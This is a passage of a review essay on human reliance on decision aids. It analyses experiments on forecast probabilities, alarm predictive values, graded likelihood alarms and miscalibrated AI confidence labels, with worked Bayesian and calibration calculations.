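If the gain from following right advice equals the loss from following wrong advice, the break-even probability is 50%. If the loss from a wrong command is twice the gain from a right one, it rises to 67%. Advice with a 60% chance of being right would then be harmful to follow as a command, but worth following as a status report with equal gain and loss.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. The formula is less strict, because a command display is also worth using if it is right often enough. The formula also suggests another remedy, telling the pilot when the probability has fallen below that threshold, which their experiment could not test.

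### Salting the roads

Weather forecasters can supply probabilities that are easier to check for accuracy. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports experiments about icy roads that used such probabilities, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three of these experiments in detail.

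Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If the roads were left unsalted and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students who played well earned a few real dollars.

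All four groups saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. Another also saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. The remaining two also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100 "like this".

LeClerc generated the temperatures from the same distributions that gave the probabilities, so the probabilities were calibrated, within the limits of a small set of nights. For example, it froze on about 11% of the nights marked between 10% and 16%. For half the nights, he doubled the spread of possible temperatures, which raised the average forecast error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F and narrowed the range of stated probabilities from 10–51% to 26–51%. This made the probabilities less able to separate one night from another but kept them in line with the outcomes.

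The table gives the results for the 150 students who encountered the smaller errors first. The costs are nightly averages in excess of the best possible policy's cost. They are calculated from the probability of freezing, so luck does not affect them.

| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
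| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both kinds of probability led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone, and to higher trust. Advice made no significant difference to either.

Even the most successful group did worse than a manager would have done by ignoring every forecast and salting every night. With the smaller errors, the group paid about $1,013 a night, compared with $1,000 for salting every night and $924 for the best possible policy. With the larger errors, the group paid about $1,320, and salting every night was the best policy because the chance of freezing never fell below 26%.

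### What the probability added to the temperature

Resolution probably explains little of the improvement. The probability of freezing varied from night to night, but so did the temperature forecast, and the correlation between the two was above 0.9 in absolute value. Students without a probability could therefore rank the nights from safe to risky almost as well as those who had one, but they had to guess what chance of freezing went with a forecast of 34°F.

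Showing a probability mattered most when the forecast errors doubled. The temperature forecasts stayed the same, but a forecast of 34°F now meant a higher chance of freezing. On 22 nights when salting was the right choice at both error levels, students who saw a probability salted 64% of the time with the smaller errors and 72% with the larger ones. Students who didn't see one salted less often after seeing the forecasts miss by more, dropping from 63% to 58%.

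Even with calibrated figures, most students used the wrong threshold. Among the few who described a cut-off, the average was 31% for those who saw percentages and 27 days out of 100 for those who saw frequencies, both well above the correct 17%. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. On nights with a stated probability of 17% to 23%, students who saw probabilities salted less often than students who did not.

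They came out ahead because mistakes near the threshold cost little. Leaving the roads unsalted at a probability of 18% costs an expected $1,080, which is $80 more than salting. At 45% it costs $2,700, or $1,700 more. A student who waits for 30% before salting makes many small errors like the first but avoids large ones like the second.

### Good advice that looked wrong

The advice group did poorly even though the advice on the screen was the best policy in the long run. A student who followed it would have had no extra cost.

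However, the advice would often have looked wrong. When the errors were large, the advice was to salt every night, although the average chance of freezing was only 36%. On nearly two nights in three, a student who followed it would have paid $1,000 and then seen that the roads would have stayed clear anyway. Counting how often an aid was right was a fair way to judge it in the vessel task, but would have been misleading here, because the advice depended on the size of the penalty as well as the likelihood of ice. A student who saw "36%" knew beforehand that the roads would not freeze on most such nights.

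LeClerc suspected that students ignored the advice because nobody had explained it. In his second experiment, some students read the full calculation behind the 17% rule, and others read why following the advice gives better results in the long run, with a comparison to tossing coins. Neither explanation improved trust or the expected cost of decisions. The advice itself did have one benefit this time, on nights close to the threshold, when students given unexplained advice made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students given no advice.

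LeClerc's third experiment combined advice with a probability. Students who saw both paid an expected $1,034 a night when the probability was a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as days out of 100, while those who saw only the temperature paid $1,121. LeClerc argues that the combination keeps the advantages of each, but the evidence is weak because no group in that experiment saw a probability without advice. Students also remained reluctant to act at low probabilities. Just above the threshold, those who saw advice and a percentage failed to salt on 60% of nights, compared with 55% for those who saw only the temperature.

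### Trust after bad forecasts

LeClerc also suggests that probabilities protect trust against forecast errors. His data support a protective effect on decisions, which deteriorated less among students who had a probability. Trust was higher in those groups throughout, but when the errors grew, it did not fall by significantly different amounts between formats.

The order of the nights also mattered. The other 134 students met the larger errors first, and for them the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Their trust was still lower when the better forecasts arrived, averaging 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who had started with those same forecasts. Probabilities that were calibrated from the start seem to have done little for people whose early experience had been poor.

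### Is it the number, or the information in it?

The icing experiment, which people often cite as evidence that showing an aid's confidence causes better reliance, compared two groups of pilots who differed in more than the information they had. One group also had an extra display that moved and kept a history. A moving gauge could lead pilots to look at the icing system more often, or remind them that the aid was fallible, even if its movements were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

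Distinguishing between these explanations would require two more groups of pilots. One would see the overall reliability on an equally prominent gauge, and the other would see a gauge that moved just as much but at random. If the random gauge also reduced stalls, attention would be the more likely cause. With only fifteen pilots in each group, a few unusually good or bad ones could also affect the comparison.

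The road experiment has a different confound. Students who saw a probability learned from it that the forecasts had become less certain, while students who saw only a temperature had to infer this from the misses. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the added information. Stating the probability as a percentage or as days out of 100 led to similar decisions, which suggests that the information mattered more than the wording.

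Parmar's experiment with a simulated storm display comes closer to a clean test, because three of the four groups saw the same kind of figure and only its accuracy varied. The 324 students judged whether a route would stay clear of a storm, then stated their confidence in that judgement. The table gives the Brier scores of the displays and of the students' confidence.

| Display | Display's Brier score | Students' Brier score |
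|---|---|---|
| Radar only | – | 0.24 |
| Radar and least accurate probabilities | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Radar and intermediate probabilities | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Radar and most accurate probabilities | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With radar alone, students had a Brier score of about 0.25, which is what they would have got by stating 50% every time. Adding the least accurate probabilities improved this by only 0.02. Most of the gain came from making the probabilities more accurate, so simply showing a number can't explain it. The Brier score doesn't show whether better calibration or better resolution was responsible.

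The students also left much of the information unused. Someone who copied the display's probability would have roughly matched its score. The radar-only group scored 0.24. Relative to that baseline, students achieved about 30% of the possible improvement with the least accurate display, 40% with the intermediate one and 50% with the best. Nobody had told them how accurate their display was, so they had to learn this from feedback, which may be easier when the display is nearly always on the right side of 50%.

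Trust was only loosely related to the accuracy of the probabilities. On a 12-item questionnaire, students with the least accurate probabilities reported less trust than those with either of the better displays, but no other difference between groups was significant. Students' trust scores were clearly related to the quality of their confidence judgements only with the best display, where the correlation with Brier score was −0.53 (a lower Brier score is better). Parmar suspects that the questionnaire explains the weak relationship, because it includes items on whether the system is deceptive or underhanded and is better suited to other kinds of automation. Each student also saw only one display, so had no other to compare it with. Only 21 pilots took part, two of them in the radar-only group, and these numbers are too small to show whether professionals would behave differently.

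### Following a figure the right amount

Operators can rely more on an aid when its confidence is higher and still not rely on it appropriately. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. An aid gave its confidence that one was present as 75%, 50% or 25%, and targets were present at exactly those rates. The figures were therefore calibrated, with a resolution of 0.042 out of a possible 0.25.

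With clear images, students reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of cases at the three confidence levels. Spain and Bliss describe this compliance as calibrated to the aid's confidence. But they also warn that students reported a target in 63% of the empty images when the aid's confidence was 75%, and in only 26% when it was 25%. They compare this to automation bias, the habit of using an aid's output as a substitute for thinking.

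If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the opposite criticism, that students relied on the aid too little, is more accurate. At 50% confidence the figure was no help, and the reported averages imply that students were right about 62% of the time from what they could see. At 75% they were right about 70% of the time. Reporting a target every time would have been right in 75% of cases, with a false alarm on every empty image. The students agreed with the aid about as often as it was right, but at 75% they would have done better to agree with it nearly always.

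Their reliance also depended on how the experimenters had described the aid. Half the students read that it was a highly advanced system, and half that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the stated confidence was 75%, students who thought the aid was advanced reported a target on about 20 of 24 images, compared with 18 for those who thought it was obsolete. The confidence figures were equally accurate for both groups.

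## Threat detection and graded alarms: which figure to give, and how many levels

Spain and Bliss showed their students the chance that a target was present. Detectors usually come with a hit rate, the share of real threats that set off the alarm. But an operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are real threats, which can be very different.

Suppose that a detector screens 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat, and is right about 90% of the bags of each kind.

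| Output | Threat | No threat | Total | Output is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 | 98.8% |

The detector's hit rate is 90%, but only half of its alarms are real. For every 10 dangerous bags there are 90 harmless ones. The detector flags 90% of the dangerous bags and 10% of the harmless ones, which is nine bags of each kind.

The last column gives the detector's predictive values, meaning the chance that a given output is right. For an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

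predictive value = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where h is the hit rate, b is the base rate (the share of all cases that contain a threat) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm). The next table applies the formula, and the matching one for silence, to the same detector in three places.

| Base rate | An alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
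| 30% | 79% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

An operator who takes the 90% hit rate as the chance that an alarm is real is therefore using a figure that is much too high, and the error grows as threats become rarer. If the display attaches the detector's overall reliability, also 90%, to every output, that figure is calibrated but has no resolution. The two predictive values are calibrated and have some resolution (0.035 out of a possible 0.09), because they separate alarms, which are doubtful, from silences, which are almost certainly correct.

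A drawback of predictive values is that they depend on how common threats are. A label of 50% that was accurate where one bag in ten is dangerous will be far too high where one in a hundred is. The hit rate stays the same as long as the threats are equally easy to detect, which may be why manufacturers have that figure available.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport detector that correctly classifies 95% of bags with threats and 95% of bags without them. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, only 16% of alarms are real. They add that, leaving aside the harm from missing a threat, the security officer needs to search only 16 bags for every 100 alarms. But the alarms all look alike to her, so she can't tell which 16 to search. She should search either every bag that sets off the alarm or none of them, depending on the burden of a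 search and the harm from a missed threat.

### Acting on alarms and acting on silence

Alarm researchers have separate words for the operator's responses to the two outputs. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, is taking no action when there is no alarm. The rest of this section uses "reliance" in the narrow sense. (A few papers swap the terms, including one discussed below.)

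The distinction matters because an operator may have good reason to do one and not the other. With the detector in the first table, she could reasonably ignore bags that don't set off an alarm and still open every bag that does.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only reliance (trusting the system when it is silent), but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when it sounds an alarm). Operators who had heard too many false alarms apparently came to doubt the whole system, even though there is usually no threat when an oversensitive detector is silent.

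False alarms sometimes have no visible effect. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students steer a simulated mining drill while listening for a tone that meant a cart was full. The four versions of the detector were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones, but their thresholds differed. The most lenient sounded for 91% of full carts and 15% of empty ones, and the strictest for 67% and 3%. Students checked the cart after about 97% of tones in every version.

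The researchers think this was because the students lost almost nothing by looking, and the payoffs support this explanation. Drilling earned 3 minerals a second, so students lost about 6 by looking for two seconds, while a full cart was worth 100. Looking was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%, and in all four versions the tone was right more than half the time. The students may have noticed the false alarms and had no reason to change what they did.

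### Three ways to describe one detector

Du and colleagues compared the figures directly. They analysed data from 60 university students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, as if controlling a swarm of drones. In each ten-second trial, the students were also given four new photographs, one of which might show a person who counted as a threat. A detector either gave a spoken and visual alert of "Danger" or stayed silent. The students could accept its output or switch screens to check the photographs, but they couldn't steer while looking.

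Each participant worked with a less reliable detector for 50 trials and a more reliable one for another 50. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but participants were not told this. Three groups each received a different description of the same two detectors.

| Group | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values | 54% for alerts, 92% for silence | 78% for alerts, 97% for silence |
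| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% of threats, 69% of non-threats | 93% of threats, 89% of non-threats |

The correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" and the correct rejection rate "specificity". Du and colleagues explained each group's figures and had participants calculate them for a worked example until they got the answer right, so if participants later had trouble with the rates, it wasn't because they didn't know the definitions.

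The researchers counted compliance only when a participant reported a threat without looking at the photographs, and reliance only when the participant neither looked nor reported a threat. In the results below, the first number in each cell is for the less reliable detector. The total score combines steering, worth up to 10 points a trial, with detection, worth up to 5.

| Measure | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
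|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 100) | 53, 77 | 53, 72 | 59, 70 |
| Compliance | 32%, 58% | 18%, 48% | 33%, 55% |
| Reliance | 47%, 80% | 84%, 91% | 38%, 60% |
| Correct detections and rejections | 84%, 90% | 86%, 91% | 85%, 90% |
| Total score | 10.6, 12.2 | 11.0, 12.2 | 9.9, 11.4 |

The kind of figure had a large effect on reliance but no significant effect on trust, compliance or detection. With the less reliable detector, participants who knew the predictive values left about 22 of the 26 silent trials alone, compared with 12 for those who knew the overall reliability and 10 for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

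Resolution seems a good explanation for the gap between 22 and 12. The overall figure of 74% made the detector's silence look riskier than it was, but the predictive values showed that silence was right 92% of the time. The advantage was smaller with the more reliable detector, whose two predictive values were 19 points apart instead of 38. By Murphy's formula, the resolution of the predictive values was 0.036 for the less reliable detector and 0.008 for the more reliable one.

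The hit and correct rejection rates probably did harm by miscalibrating participants' estimates. A participant who took 69% to be the chance that silence was right would have underestimated it by 23 points, and would have had good reason to keep looking. She would have had to guess the base rate and apply Bayes' theorem while steering to work out the chance that an alarm or silence was right. Du and colleagues did not ask participants how they had read the figures, so this explanation is a guess.

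The effect on total score was smaller. Participants who knew the overall reliability and those who knew the predictive values scored significantly higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates, mostly because they steered better. The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment is good evidence against quoting hit rates, and weaker evidence that the extra resolution of predictive values improves performance.

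Du and colleagues are mistaken to judge reliance by how close it is to the predictive value, a standard that puts 84% near an ideal of 92%. A participant who looked at a random 8% of silent trials would catch only 8% of the misses. Looking during a silent trial could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, because silence was wrong only 8% of the time and a detection was worth 5 points. If looking away lost more than that in steering, the ideal was to rely on silence every time.

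Participants checked nearly every alert, which looks too cautious by the same standard but may have been sensible. After an alert from the less reliable detector, reporting without looking at the photographs earned nothing in 46% of cases, and looking could save most of those points. Some participants, though, said they checked because the steering task was boring and they preferred the pictures.

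The groups behaved differently although their trust hardly differed, which is consistent with other doubts about whether trust explains behaviour. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey varied only an alarm's reliability and found that participants' response rates followed the reliability they perceived. They note that other recent research had also failed to show that reliability affects behaviour through trust.

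Du and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether disclosing reliability helps because they disclosed different figures. In a 2016 experiment by Walliser and colleagues, people who knew how often drones identified targets correctly used the automation more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people what was in effect a hit rate, "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and saw no sign of a benefit. These results fit that explanation, but Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with those of a previous study, which is a weak test.

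### Friend or unknown

A soldier using a combat identification system sends a microwave or laser signal towards a potential target, and a friendly soldier's equipment returns it. A returned signal is therefore strong evidence that the target is a friend. If nothing comes back, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose equipment has failed.

If 500 of 1,000 encounters are with friends, and 90% of friends' equipment answers, there will be 550 unknowns, of which 500 (91%) will be enemies. If 900 of the encounters are with friends, there will be 190 unknowns, and only 53% will be enemies. A soldier who learned in the first setting how often an unknown is an enemy would be dangerously overconfident in the second, even though the equipment worked equally well in both.

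Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated such a system, in which "friend" was always correct but "unknown" was not. Half the participants were told the predictive value of "unknown", and Du and colleagues report that this had a positive effect on trust and reliance. Disclosure did not change the aid's outputs, so the benefit must have come from what participants knew about "unknown", most likely because it improved the calibration of their own estimates.

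Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then tested how to display the figure, comparing a pie chart with a random mesh, and an integrated display with a separate one. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and distinguished targets better with the integrated display and with the mesh. The experiment varied the format but not the aid's calibration or resolution. Perhaps an integrated display helps because the operator can see the probability without looking away from the target. If so, it would also be a poor choice for a figure that is often wrong.

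Even a good format for showing likelihood may not improve detection. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) put rings on simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a target, and the rings did not seem to improve people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise.

Without such figures, people may rely too heavily on these aids. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) used aids that were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level, participants wrongly followed the aid more often than they wrongly rejected it. Disclosing reliability may be difficult, however. Jamieson told Motherboard, for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that the people who know how reliable real systems are regard the information as sensitive. His group therefore tries to work out how reliable an aid must be to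 help a soldier.

### Splitting the alarm into red and amber

Most detectors score how strongly a case resembles a threat and sound an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A designer can use the same score to grade the alarms. Suppose the baggage detector's 180 alarms consist of 80 strong ones, shown in red, and 100 weaker ones, shown in amber.

| Output | Cases | Real threats | Chance of a threat |
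|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| Amber | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Red and amber together | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Silence | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |

After the split, half of the alarms are still correct, the detector still catches the same 90 threats, and the figures are still calibrated. Only resolution has changed, rising from 0.035 to 0.055.

Researchers call this a likelihood alarm. It gives an operator two thresholds at once. Answering only red alarms is the same as using a stricter detector, which catches 70 threats with 10 false alarms. Answering amber alarms too catches another 20 threats but also adds 80 false alarms.

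Splitting alarms into amber and red is useful only if it changes what the operator does. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and has a loss of 1, and she checks a bag whenever ignoring it has a higher expected loss. She should then check a plain alarm if the loss from a missed threat is more than 2, an amber alarm if it is more than 5, and a silent bag only if it is more than 82. If that loss is 50, she should check every alarm and no silent bag, with or without the colours. The added resolution then helps her only if she can use it to decide what to check first, or to act on red alarms without checking.

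It becomes more useful when the cost of checking varies. Suppose that a missed threat costs 10, and that a check costs 1 in a quiet moment and 4 in a busy one. Half the alarms of each colour come at busy times. With plain alarms, the operator should always check, since ignoring one costs 5 on average. Her 180 checks cost 90 × 1 + 90 × 4 = 450. With colours, she should skip the 50 amber alarms that come when she is busy, at an expected loss of 2 each. Her total falls to

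90 × 1 + 40 × 4 + 50 × 2 = 350

She misses ten more threats and still comes out ahead, because her attention was worth more elsewhere.

### Where the extra levels helped

Experiments with graded alarms mostly test for this kind of benefit, so they give people a second task. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people perform a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or from "no signal". A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can improve how people divide their attention and don't necessarily make the work more demanding.

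Wiczorek and Manzey explain in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that most plain alarm systems give many false alarms, so operators either ignore the alarms, which is unsafe, or check them all, which leaves less time for other work. When Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with plain ones, the main benefit was to the other task. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that better figures improved steering and left detection about the same. Judging a graded alarm only by how many threats people detect could therefore miss most of its value.

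Not every comparison favours grading. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task resembling flight control while an alert warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. A three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments with the same type of cockpit display, in which likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a low threshold. The two works probably shouldn't count as independent evidence, given the shared author and similar tasks. Their results also conflict, since more false alerts went with better performance on the other task in the journal article but worse performance in the dissertation.

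The pilots may have treated both kinds of alert alike, which could explain the null results. A conflict with another aircraft is serious enough that a pilot might look for the traffic whatever the colour of the warning, like the operator above for whom a missed threat costs 50.

### When operators neglect amber

Amber alarms are designed to be less believable than red ones. Studies of plain alarms since the 1990s have found that when fewer than half are real, people respond slowly and sometimes stop responding altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Grading concentrates the doubtful cases in amber, so the effect is likely to be stronger there than it was for the original 50% alarm. According to Du and colleagues' summary of experiments with graded alarms, people generally trusted and depended on the high-likelihood alerts more than the others.

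Graded alarms are meant to let operators ignore some alarms, which is harmful only when a miss is serious. An operator who ignores every amber alarm saves 100 checks and misses 20 threats she would have caught. If each miss is as bad as 3 extra checks, she comes out ahead by the equivalent of 40 checks. If each is as bad as 50, she is worse off by the equivalent of 900, and would have done much better with the plain alarm, which she might have answered. Critics of graded cockpit warnings have raised this concern, arguing that pilots would become less responsive overall.

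Low response rates to the lower level therefore don't show by themselves that operators are making a mistake. To judge that, a researcher would also need to know the mix of alert types, the cost of checking and the penalty for a miss. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey examined the first two in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Laboratories usually set the penalty for a miss at a few points or dollars.

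### How many levels

Adding a level helps only if the proportion of real threats in it differs from that in the neighbouring levels. Suppose the designer splits amber into 50 cases with a 30% chance of a threat and 50 with a 10% chance. This adds 0.001 to the detector's resolution, a twentieth of what the division into red and amber added. It would change the operator's decisions only if missing a threat were between 3.3 and 10 times as bad as having to make a check.

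The operator's options also limit how many levels are useful. If she can act, check or ignore, and the consequences of each response never change, three levels are enough, because any further level leads to one of the same three responses. More levels become useful when the consequences vary from case to case, or when she has her own evidence to combine with the aid's. For example, a pilot who has already seen something odd through the window might reasonably respond to a 30% alert but not to a 10% one.

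Few studies directly compare alarms with different numbers of levels. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk noted that nobody had done so for likelihood alarms, and tested a two-stage alarm against three- and four-stage ones. Finer grading led to significantly fewer wrong decisions. This gives some support to using more levels, but the best number will depend on how well the detector can separate its cases and on what operators can do differently at each level.

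Colours, like hit rates, can mislead operators when the proportion of dangerous bags changes. If the baggage detector moves to an airport where one bag in a hundred is dangerous, only 39% of its red alarms and 2% of its amber alarms will be real. The colours will look the same, so an operator trained at the old airport will take them to mean what they meant there. A numerical label would make the change visible, provided that somebody recalculates it.

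### An advanced aid and an obsolete one

Operators may also read the same level differently depending on what they have heard about the aid. Students in Spain and Bliss's study did so after reading that their aid was advanced or obsolete. The display resembled a graded alarm, with a red bar for 75%, orange for 50% and yellow for 25%. The description did not change the aid's calibration or resolution.

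The description made no significant difference with clear images, but with poor images it mattered at the two higher levels. At 50%, students reported a target on 15.7 of 24 trials if they thought the aid was advanced and on 12.8 if they thought it was obsolete. They also gave more false alarms if they thought it was advanced, on 68% of empty images compared with 58%. At the lowest level, 25%, the description had no significant effect.

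The result at 50% is the most informative because the aid's figure favoured neither answer, yet students who believed in the aid still took the orange bar as a reason to report a target. At 75%, the best policy was to report a target nearly every time, so the stronger response to the advanced aid was less of a mistake. Students with the "obsolete" detector strayed further from that policy.

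## Puzzles and dot displays: experiments that make the stated probability wrong

Spain and Bliss's students saw accurate figures, whatever they had read about the aid. Aids in real use often display inaccurate figures, and an operator might believe them, learn to correct for them, or stop looking at them. Several research groups have built aids that display misleading confidence to find out which happens.

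In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, published in March 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an "AI" recommendation labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten puzzles and a wrong one to the other ten. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so an aid that was right half the time was still much more accurate than they were.

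The researchers compared eight puzzles on which confidence matched correctness (high when right, low when wrong) with seven on which the pattern was reversed (low when right, high when wrong). The other five had medium confidence.

| Measure | Confidence matched | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
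| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of answers in which the participant took right advice or resisted wrong advice. When the participant already agreed with the advice, a rise in confidence counts as appropriate if both were right, and a fall counts if both were wrong. Automation bias is the odds that participants who started with the right answer and received wrong advice gave up their answer, divided by the odds that they kept it. Conservatism bias is the odds that participants who started with a wrong answer and received right advice stayed wrong, divided by the odds that they switched. For either bias, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

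If 26% of first answers were correct, as in the pilot, these ratios imply that people took correct advice about 60% of the time when its confidence was high and 20% of the time when it was low. They would have given up a correct answer for wrong advice about a third of the time at high confidence and one time in seven at low confidence. Rejecting correct advice was the bigger problem, mainly because so many first answers were wrong.

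### What "calibrated" meant

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched puzzles calibrated and conclude that calibration is the key to good performance. But a single answer can't be calibrated. A calibrated aid is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it states 80% confidence, and under their definition each of those errors would count as miscalibration.

The two sets of puzzles differ in how confidence relates to correctness. In the matched set, every high label went with a right answer and every low label with a wrong one, and in the other set this was reversed. Murphy's resolution is equally perfect in both, because it ignores which label has the higher observed frequency. A measure that does respond to order is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for the matched set and 0 for the other. (A value of 0.5 would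 mean that confidence was unrelated to correctness.)

The sets could also have differed in how much of the advice was right, which would have confounded the comparison. The paper doesn't report how many recommendations were right in each set, but its test statistics allow an estimate. With 184 answers per puzzle, the reported results for appropriate reliance fit seven high-confidence puzzles and eight low-confidence ones. The two sets must then have contained the same number of right recommendations, and the widths of the intervals around the bias scores suggest four in each.

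| Label | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |

If this is correct, how often the advice was right doesn't explain the result. Someone who ignored the labels and always followed the aid would have scored 50% on the matched puzzles and 57% on the mismatched ones, gains of about 24 and 31 points over the pilot's 26%. The actual gain on the mismatched puzzles was only 2 points, and the labels are the most likely reason.

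Another confound is that the sets contained different puzzles, since every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. Some right answers are easy to recognise once pointed out, and if more of those happened to have a high label, accuracy would have risen for that reason too. Fregosi and colleagues chose puzzles of comparable difficulty, but they acknowledge the problem and recommend randomising the order in future.

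The split also shows that the participants were using one aid, not two. Its advice was right 57% of the time when labeled high confidence, 40% when labeled medium and 50% when labeled low, so the labels were nearly worthless. The researchers sorted its answers into one set where believing the labels helped and another where it didn't. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, but it can't show how much better they would do with a calibrated aid than with a miscalibrated one.

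*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) compares whole aids, one well calibrated and others overconfident or underconfident. The overconfident aids improved people's accuracy less than the calibrated one because people followed bad advice, and the underconfident aids did so because people rejected good advice. These explanations come from a statistical analysis of participants' behavior, so they are less certain than the comparison between aids.

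### Moving the scale without losing the information

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) changed the stated probabilities while keeping almost all the information in them. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI system's answer and stated confidence about which colour was most common, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had.

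The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. The researchers generated its confidence on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 50% is 0, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. In the "standard" condition, confidence varied around 1 for right answers and around −1 for wrong answers, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The "overconfidence" condition added 1 to every value and the "underconfidence" condition subtracted 1. The "reverse" condition swapped the two distributions, so wrong answers generally had higher confidence than right ones.

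Adding a constant does not change the order of the figures, so someone who knew how the scale worked could judge about 97% of answers correctly in any condition, apart from small losses from rounding to the nearest 10%.

| Condition | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfidence | 62% | 88% |
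| Reverse | 42% | 69% |

Participants in the overconfidence condition accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. After 40 trials, they had fully recovered the losses caused by the inflated figures.

It is tempting to read the standard condition as a calibrated aid, with the others as departures from it. The published settings show otherwise. Because the AI was right half the time, the odds that an answer with stated log-odds x was right equal the height of the bell curve for right answers at x divided by the height of the one for wrong answers. Taking logarithms gives

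true log-odds = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8x

If x is the log-odds of the stated probability, a calibrated aid would have true log-odds of x, but this aid's are 8x. When it states 60%, x is 0.405, so the true log-odds are 3.24 and the chance of being right is 96%. The true log-odds are 8(x − 1) for overconfidence, 8(x + 1) for underconfidence and −8x for the reversed scale.

| Stated probability | Standard | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Reverse |
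|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 4% | over 99% |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 77% | over 99% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99% | 23% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 96% | over 99% | under 1% |

The standard condition was badly underconfident, with all its figures much too close to 50%. Its expected calibration error works out at about 26 points, compared with 29 for both the overconfidence and underconfidence conditions and 70 for the reversed one. Even the "overconfident" AI understated its reliability when it displayed 80% or more.

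The similar final scores in the first three conditions show that people can learn fairly quickly to use a distorted scale when it separates right answers from wrong ones this cleanly. They don't show that miscalibration did no harm, because all three conditions were miscalibrated by about the same amount.

### How people relearn a scale

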